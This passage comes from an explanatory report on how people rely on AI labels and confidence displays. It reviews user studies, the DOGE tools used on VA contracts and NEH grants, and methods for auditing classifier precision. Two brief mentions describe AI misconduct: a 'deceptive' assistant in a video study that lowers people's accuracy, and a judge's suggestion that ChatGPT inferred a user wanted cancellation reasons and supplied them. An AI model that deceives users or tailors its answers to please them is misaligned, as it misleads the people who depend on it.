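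In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students ten difficult visual puzzles. For each puzzle, students chose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. Twenty students worked alone and averaged 24.6% correct. The other 80 saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong, in one of four formats. These groups averaged between 53.5% and 60.5% correct, with no significant differences.

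When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation chose the right answer in 16.2% of cases (13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for students who saw a probability for each option. Each group had 20 students, who each faced four AI errors. The test across the four formats fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = .055), so the gap might be due to chance.

Comparing the two groups also calls for caution because the students saw different errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while the probabilities came from a network trained on these puzzles. The 16.2% also doesn't mean that students accepted all the other errors, because with eight options, a student could reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one.

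Students who saw explanations also accepted more of the AI's right answers (84.2%) than students who saw probabilities (75.8%). Students who saw probabilities were still slightly more accurate overall because the AI was wrong so often. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, students with explanations would score about 77% and students with probabilities about 72%.

The result reversed when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other students logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, again six right and four wrong:

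| Format | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the model's explanations were clearly best, and only the students who saw them did better than the AI's 60%. One reason may be that ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the probabilities were little use for finding errors. Another may be that students can check a verbal argument about a verbal question line by line, without first having to translate it back into shapes as they would a description of a visual pattern.

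Explanations did less well in a larger experiment. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either someone's income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change accuracy.

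The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict with the LSAT result. A reader can find the flaw in a bad logical argument, but a plausible story about why a student will fail gives the reader little to check. A label of "opioids: Present" with the quotation "Suboxone" is more like the logic question, because the official can look for the word in the file and judge whether it supports the label.

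Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In an earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence in their answers rose only when they saw the explanation.

Explaining the AI's uncertainty may add little to showing it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people were equally confident in their decisions whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

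### Words such as "likely"

Many tools express confidence in words, which different people interpret very differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines older studies and puts "very likely" at a probability of about 0.85. For "likely", one of those studies found an average of 0.72, and in another the middle half of the answers ran from 0.55 to 0.85. An official whose threshold for accepting a label is 0.80 could reasonably read "likely" as above or below it.

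*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The review also reports that people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. "Possible fentanyl exposure" may therefore sound more probable than "possible late payment" even if the classifier gave both a probability of 0.4.

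*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five expressions on which people agree well enough to form a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". That agreement can still be loose, as the wide range for "possible" shows. An office that uses words should print the number beside them.

### What readers infer from a model's text

People judge a tool's reliability from its writing when it gives neither a confidence figure nor a deliberate expression of doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people that measured how well they do this. Participants read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the models' ordinary explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with probabilities computed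 from the models' tokens, which the participants never saw.

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Readers also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors that the models' text did not convey.

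In further experiments, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In an office, a long justification can therefore make a doubtful label seem more reliable.

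Matching the wording of explanations to the model's probability substantially reduced readers' calibration error and improved their ability to identify wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to fit the model's probability, rather than by running a new experiment in which every explanation was matched. The models tested are also old, and the method works only if a model's probabilities are informative.

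### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A single uncertainty score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

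One group saw no uncertainty, and another saw one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. The fourth saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red. These were the averages:

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
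| Score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

No display improved accuracy, and the differences could all be due to chance. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (89%, compared with 83% without an uncertainty display) and when it was wrong (57%, compared with 52%). People may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed, although a low token probability can simply mean that the model could have chosen a synonym.

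Showing people a diagram with scores for the reasoning steps made them check less. They clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches, and they became less confident in their own answers. They may have treated the scores as a check on the answer, even though the same model produced both. An office that displays such a diagram should monitor whether its officials still open the file.

Villavicencio and colleagues used token probabilities for the shading and stated confidences for the other two displays, so the displays differed in their measure of uncertainty as well as in format. They did not select cases in which these numbers were informative, and a better measure might have produced different results with the same designs.

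### General warnings

Chatbots commonly display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Like a statement of overall accuracy, it is the same for every answer, so users can't tell from it which answers are wrong. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed warnings about using chatbots for health information work better.

Of the 500 participants, 116 saw only the usual line, which appeared below five sample conversations. The other 384 first read a set of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a harmful or inappropriate reply. Some sets covered risks specific to health, and some also explained how language models produce such errors.

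The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health reduced trust more than general ones did. Explaining the mechanism had no significant effect. People who had read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot (3.85, compared with 3.97). They became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

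Lower trust is an improvement only if it leads people to reject wrong answers more than right ones. Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes and did not ask participants to accept or reject answers, so their results can't show whether lower trust has this effect. The experiment also can't show whether the standard line has any effect, because every participant in the comparison group saw it.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

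When a file is doubtful, an official often does best to postpone the decision and phone the clinic. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that an AI answer makes people much less willing to withhold judgment. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

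The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer:

| Experiment | No payment: without AI | With AI | Payment: without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
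| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded wrong answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence also measured | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice always shown | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five, but all five show the same pattern. Among unpaid participants, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some of them must therefore have given up answers they would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge with guesses. Their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Payment made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but most of the gap in "I don't know" answers remained.

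Because access to the AI was randomly assigned, the experiments are good evidence that access caused the change. They don't show that people were unreasonable to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, since its advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that, and most people's experience is with chatbots that are usually right about simple facts.

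The payments in experiment 2 made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Paid participants with access to the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was consistent with what they believed. Their mistake was believing the AI's advice, which came with no number or warning that might have changed their minds.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) compared helpful and deceptive AI assistants. The helpful assistant substantially improved people's accuracy. The deceptive one considerably reduced it, but people who had not watched the video remained just as confident. The drop in accuracy is a result of the study's design, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the same questions correctly.

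Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right. For an office, it would be more useful to test whether displaying a low confidence with the advice makes people willing to answer "I don't know" again.

### Why the same format helps in one study and fails in another

Showing people a probability for each case helped them guess incomes but not answer LSAT questions, and showing a single score did not help with medical questions. Much of this difference probably comes from how well the numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The income experiment was designed so that half of the AI's errors had suitably low confidence, while ChatGPT-5 often gave high probabilities to its wrong LSAT answers. An office should therefore check how well its classifier's confidence ranks right labels above wrong ones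 before working on how to display that confidence.

People who doubt the tool also need some way to do better than it. Those who guessed incomes without help were right 78% of the time, almost as often as the AI, so their own judgement was a good alternative when its confidence was low. When the AI's confidence was displayed, people did better than either they or the AI could alone. But in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so doubting it made their answers slightly worse. An official who doubts a label needs the file, a phone number and enough time to check the label.

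People may not make good use of probabilities even when these are informative. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Students who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves achieved 60.5%. The researchers devised the rule after collecting the data, so it would probably do less well on new puzzles. The result still favours a deferral rule over leaving each official to interpret a percentage.

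Since results vary so much with the task, an office should test a format on its own officials. It can mix some wrong labels into files whose answers it knows, show different officials different formats, and count both the wrong labels they overrule and the right ones they accept. It would need about 100 wrong labels per format to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong labels overruled. If each official sees ten wrong labels, that means at least ten officials per format, and more in practice because some officials are more sceptical than others.

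## Making decisions when the accuracy is unknown

Thresholds, corrections and totals all depend on an error rate, and many offices that act on a model's labels don't have one. Some have never tested the classifier on their own cases, which they can fix by labelling a sample. Others learn the true answer only for the cases they act on, so they don't find out which ones the classifier missed. In others, nobody has settled what the category means, so there is no correct answer to compare a label with, and accuracy can't be measured until somebody writes a definition.

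Two American cases from 2025 show how this happens. Both involve the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that President Trump created that January.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care for military veterans, says it has 76,000 contracts. In February 2025 an executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, built an AI tool on his second day in the job to find contracts the VA could do without. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE".

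The language model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. It first extracted details such as the contract's value, and then decided whether the VA needed the contract. The prompt included an instruction to spare work that directly supported patient care, but ProPublica found that it didn't define terms such as "core medical/benefits" or "necessary consultant". The model put the value of about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service for VA offices. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients, after finding none of the requested details and treating the work as administrative.

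These examples show that the tool made serious mistakes, but not how often it made them. Reporters who look for errors among 2,000 flags will find striking ones whether half of the flags are wrong or a tenth. ProPublica does not report that anyone checked a random sample. Lavingia said that the deadline was too short to review the contracts by hand. That is a fair reason for not reviewing all 76,000, but not for skipping a sample of 100. A procurement specialist could have estimated the tool's precision to within about 10 percentage points by reading 100 randomly chosen flagged contracts in full. At half an hour per contract, this would have taken 50 hours.

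The tool's developers revised the prompt in response to errors, but ProPublica found that the revisions dealt only with contracts the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only missed flags produces a classifier that flags more, usually with lower precision.

Lavingia's main defence was that the VA terminated no contracts "without human review". He said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code's output. The VA also said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. These cancellations don't show whether the reviewers followed the label or had their own reasons.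 Staff said that earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract on DOGE's list, and an email limited the defence to 255 characters. It is unclear whether reviewers of the tool's list worked under similar limits.

How much protection a review gives depends on how many wrong flags the reviewers catch. Let *p* be the precision of the flags, *r* the share of wrong flags that reviewers reject, and *w* the share of right flags that they reject by mistake. Then:

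precision after review = *p*(1 − *w*) / [*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

In the office with 10,000 files, 27% of flags are right. If reviewers reject 90% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones, 78% of the remaining flags are right. If they reject only half of the wrong flags and still 5% of the right ones, 41% are. Knowing that a person reviewed a flag is therefore not enough to tell how likely it is to be right. An office can estimate *r* and *w* by mixing known wrong labels into its officials' work, as in the test of display formats.

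### Misses that nobody sees

Suppose the office investigates all 670 flagged files and confirms opioid misuse in 180. It now knows the precision of those flags but almost nothing about the other 9,330 files. The classifier's sensitivity is 90% if those files contain 20 positives, 50% if they contain 180, and 10% if they contain 1,620, and the investigation records would be the same in all three cases.

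Even the measured precision can be wrong if officials choose which flags to investigate. With time for only 200 of the 670, they would naturally take the most worrying ones. If 100 of those are correct, the measured precision will be 50%. The true figure is still 27%, because only 80 of the remaining 470 flags are correct. The office can avoid this by choosing at random some of the flags it investigates.

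The action taken on a classification determines which errors stay hidden. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. When the VA uses a tool to choose which contracts to cancel, a hospital will complain if it loses maintenance for its lifts, but nobody will complain about a wasteful contract that the tool failed to flag.

Retraining can make hidden misses permanent. If caseworkers in one district use a slang word for fentanyl that the model doesn't recognise, the model won't flag their files, so officials won't investigate them. When the office trains a new version on the investigated files, the training data will contain no examples of the word, however many confirmed cases the office adds.

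The office can check for missed positives by reading a random sample of the unflagged files. If an official reads 300 and finds no positives, the office can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the 9,330 unflagged files are positive. That still allows up to 93 misses, which would mean a sensitivity as low as 66%. A sample of this size can rule out a very poor classifier but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. If there were 20 misses, the official would find none of them about half the time. Reading suspicious files more often and weighting the results, as the Pinterest engineers did, gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

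Reviewers who audit the text also can't detect facts that nobody recorded. If a father hides his opioid use from the caseworker, they need evidence from outside the file to discover that the model missed it.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholars' associations and individual grantees sued. The judge's ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes in detail how DOGE chose the grants.

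NEH staff first rated Biden-era grants by how closely they related to subjects that the new president opposed in his executive orders, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE then gave ChatGPT short project descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a reason in under 120 characters. The spreadsheet in evidence has 1,162 rows of descriptions, and ACLS (2026), one of the plaintiffs, gives the same number. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

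ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a whaling museum that planned an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton. It also answered "Yes" for old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and for an edition of ancient Roman laws because the edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".

Those labels are wrong by most people's understanding of DEI. But Fox had asked whether each project related to DEI "at all", and almost any project for the public has some connection with including people. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is possible, but the breadth of the question alone could explain many of the answers. Fox could have tested whether the prompt affected the labels by giving ChatGPT the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a neutral question.

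Without a definition of DEI, officials also couldn't settle disagreements among themselves. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873. Fox testified that the documentary was DEI because it focused on one race, while Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, testified that it was not DEI. Neither label is accurate or inaccurate until someone defines DEI for this purpose.

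The measured precision can depend greatly on the definition of DEI. For example, ChatGPT might answer "Yes" for 90 of 100 descriptions. If DEI means giving people preference by race or sex, and 9 of the 90 projects do so, the precision is 10%. If it means any subject that concerns women or a minority, and 63 of the 90 fit that definition, the precision is 70%. Fox could have written down one definition and asked two NEH specialists to apply it separately to 100 descriptions. He would have had reference labels if they mostly agreed, and would have learned that the category was too vague to act on if they didn't.

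ChatGPT's error rate can't be calculated from the published counts. McMahon found that the government had identified 1,057 grants as DEI and terminated them for that reason alone. That isn't necessarily the number of the 1,162 descriptions for which ChatGPT returned "Yes", because, according to ACLS, Fox also marked as DEI every grant that NEH staff had flagged. DOGE's cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, some 420 more than the DEI total, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept, so a "No" from ChatGPT can't have prevented many cancellations.

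McDonald reviewed the labels and on 1 April asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated "DEI Rationale" made clear that they had no DEI component. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. In the formula for precision after review, *r* is zero if others overrule the reviewer every time, however many errors the reviewer notices.

### Why the ruling did not depend on accuracy

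On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment because the government had withdrawn money from private speakers over the views it thought their projects expressed and over their association with the previous administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to terminate. DOGE also had no legal authority to terminate NEH grants.

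The ruling would have been the same if every label had matched a clear definition of DEI, because the government would still have been selecting grants by viewpoint and DOGE would still have lacked authority. McMahon wrote that many of the classifications were plainly incoherent, but that what mattered was the deliberate attempt to eliminate grants for disfavoured ideas. Accuracy would probably have mattered more to the claim that the decisions were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions. McMahon declined jurisdiction over that claim, so the ruling is not a precedent on how accurate an AI tool must be.

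The government had argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders, that it did not have to subsidise every kind of expression, and that McDonald had made the final decisions. It denied classifying grants by protected characteristics and argued that the terminations needed only a rational basis, such as rewarding merit or reducing waste. It described ChatGPT as an "intermediary step". SDNY Blog quotes McMahon's reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that no distinction could be drawn between the two. An office that acts on a model's label should expect to be held responsible for it as if an employee had written it.

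The ruling may not be final. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*).

### The break-even test

An office that lacks an exact error rate can still work out how accurate its flags would have to be. Let *G* be the gain from acting on a right flag and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. With precision *p*, the average result of acting on a flag is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive when:

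*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a wrong action costs four times what a right one gains, precision must exceed 80% for the actions to produce a net gain. For example, cancelling an unnecessary contract might save the VA $50,000, while cancelling a necessary one might cost $200,000 in delays and emergency replacements. At 80% precision, 100 cancellations would save $4 million and cost $4 million, so the VA would break even.

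This is the formula for setting a threshold on one file's probability, applied to a whole group of flags. The useful question is whether every plausible precision falls on the same side of 80%. Here are the results of four checks of 100 flags each. The rows for alcohol and inhalants come from the child welfare study, and the other two are invented:

| Flags | Right | 95% interval for precision | Against a break-even of 80% |
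|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 100 | 96% to 100% | Passes |
| Invented example A | 88 | 80% to 93% | Barely passes |
| Invented example B | 85 | 77% to 91% | Undecided |
| Inhalants | 35 | 26% to 45% | Fails |

The decision is already clear for alcohol and inhalants, so more labels would be a waste of time unless the cost ratio changes. More labels would be most useful in example B.

The intervals account only for chance variation in which flags the office checked. The proportion of positives might also fall. If it fell by half, the odds that a flag is right would fall by about half too, so a precision of 88% would drop to about 79% and example A would no longer pass. Officials may also be unsure how much harm a wrong action does. If they think it does between three and six times as much harm as a right action does good, the break-even precision lies between 75% and 86%. They don't have to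 agree on the ratio if the lowest plausible precision is above 86% or the highest is below 75%.

When the range of possible precision includes the break-even point, the office can compare the worst outcomes of acting and waiting. If *G* = 1, *L* = 4, and the office knows only that precision is between 60% and 90%, acting on 100 flags could lose as much as 100 units, while waiting could miss a gain of at most 50. Waiting is the more cautious choice, though an office with good reason to expect 90% might still choose to act.

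The test averages over the flags, so it can approve a group in which one error is catastrophic. The VA should test each kind of contract separately, so that savings on a thousand office-supply contracts do not offset the loss of its ceiling lifts. The test also weighs only the losses that the office counts, so it can approve terminations that are unlawful. Under McMahon's ruling, the NEH terminations would have been unlawful however precise the flags were.

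### Finding out before acting

Labelling a local sample is usually the best first step. It gives a quick estimate of precision, and experts applying the definition soon find out whether it is usable.

The office can also run the classifier silently, so that it labels every new file but officials don't see the labels. Officials decide as before, and the office later compares their decisions with the labels. A silent trial tests the whole system under real conditions, including truncated documents and late paperwork, and the labels can't influence the people who provide the reference. The trial takes longer when positives are rare. With 200 positive files a year, the office would wait more than eight months for the 140 it needs to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points. If the office investigates only some families, it must also investigate a random sample of the others, or the trial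 will miss the same cases as the old procedure. The office also needs a rule for when to show officials a label during the trial, so that they can act promptly if the classifier flags a child in immediate danger.

Random audits of unflagged files should continue after the launch, because cases change.

If the office can't wait, it can begin with a step that is easy to undo. The loss from wrongly cancelling a contract might be four times the gain from a right decision, while the loss from needlessly asking the hospital to explain within 30 days why it needs the contract might be half the gain. The break-even for asking is then 0.5/1.5, or 33%, so the office could ask even if the classifier is far too inaccurate to justify cancelling. The people who answer need enough time and more space than 255 characters.

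Reversing a decision does not always undo its effects. Several NEH grantees told the court that they had taken leave from their jobs or turned down other work because of their grants. Returning a scholar's grant money a year later would not recover the lost time.

The tool is the wrong choice when nobody can define the category, when even the most optimistic precision fails the break-even test, when a wrong action is irreversible and nobody has time to check, or when the answer already exists somewhere else. For example, Lavingia's tool extracted contract values from documents and made errors of tens of millions of dollars, although experts told ProPublica that public databases had accurate figures.

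### An accuracy statement for users

The people who receive the labels should know what the office has found out. Here is a model statement for the imaginary office, on the assumption that it checked both flagged and unflagged files:

> This tool flags files suggesting that a parent is misusing opioids now. Past use, treatment and prescribed Suboxone do not count. In February 2026 we tested gpt-oss:20b with version 3 of our prompt on the 10,000 files that this office opened in 2025. We drew 200 of the 670 flagged files and 1,200 of the 9,330 unflagged files at random. Two caseworkers read each file without seeing the tool's label, and phoned the clinic when the file was unclear. A supervisor settled their disagreements. Of the 200 flagged files, 54 showed current misuse (27%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 34%), so about three in four flags are wrong. Of the 1,200 unflagged files, 3 showed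 current misuse. We estimate that the tool finds about 89% of the cases that a careful reader would find, but the true figure could be from 68% to 98%. We do not know how well the tool works on the intake form that we introduced in March 2026, or on files translated from Spanish, because our sample contained only 11 of those. The tool cannot find misuse that nobody wrote down. A flag is a reason to read the file, but is not grounds for ordering treatment. We will repeat the test in February 2027, or sooner if we change the model, the prompt or the form.

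The statement leaves out the overall accuracy of about 95% because a reader would probably take it to mean that 95% of flags are right. The range for sensitivity is wide because the estimate is based on three missed cases, and printing only "89%" would hide this uncertainty. If the tool gives a confidence for each file, the statement should include a reliability table for the flagged files.

Fox could not have written even the first paragraph of such a statement for the ChatGPT screening, because he had no definition of DEI. An office that cannot write that paragraph should not run the tool on real cases.

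### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act would make parts of such a statement compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and decisions about public benefits. Article 13 requires the provider to give users instructions that state the system's expected accuracy, the measures used, and the known circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. It also requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning is trained on its own biased outputs.

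These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that ranks supply contracts would probably not count as high-risk even once the duties apply, because the list mainly concerns decisions about individual people.

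In the United States, the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support covers how to make sure clinicians can review the software's recommendations independently. The agency recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used, and how they validated it. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unusual patient information. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't set a minimum accuracy.

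TRIPOD-LLM, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is a checklist for reporting studies of language models in health care. Its 19 main items and 50 sub-items cover matters such as the model version, prompts, data and how people judged the outputs. Because it is a reporting standard, a study can follow it completely and still find that the model performed badly. A buyer can use it to see what a vendor's evaluation leaves out, but still has to test the classifier on local cases to fill in the accuracy statement.
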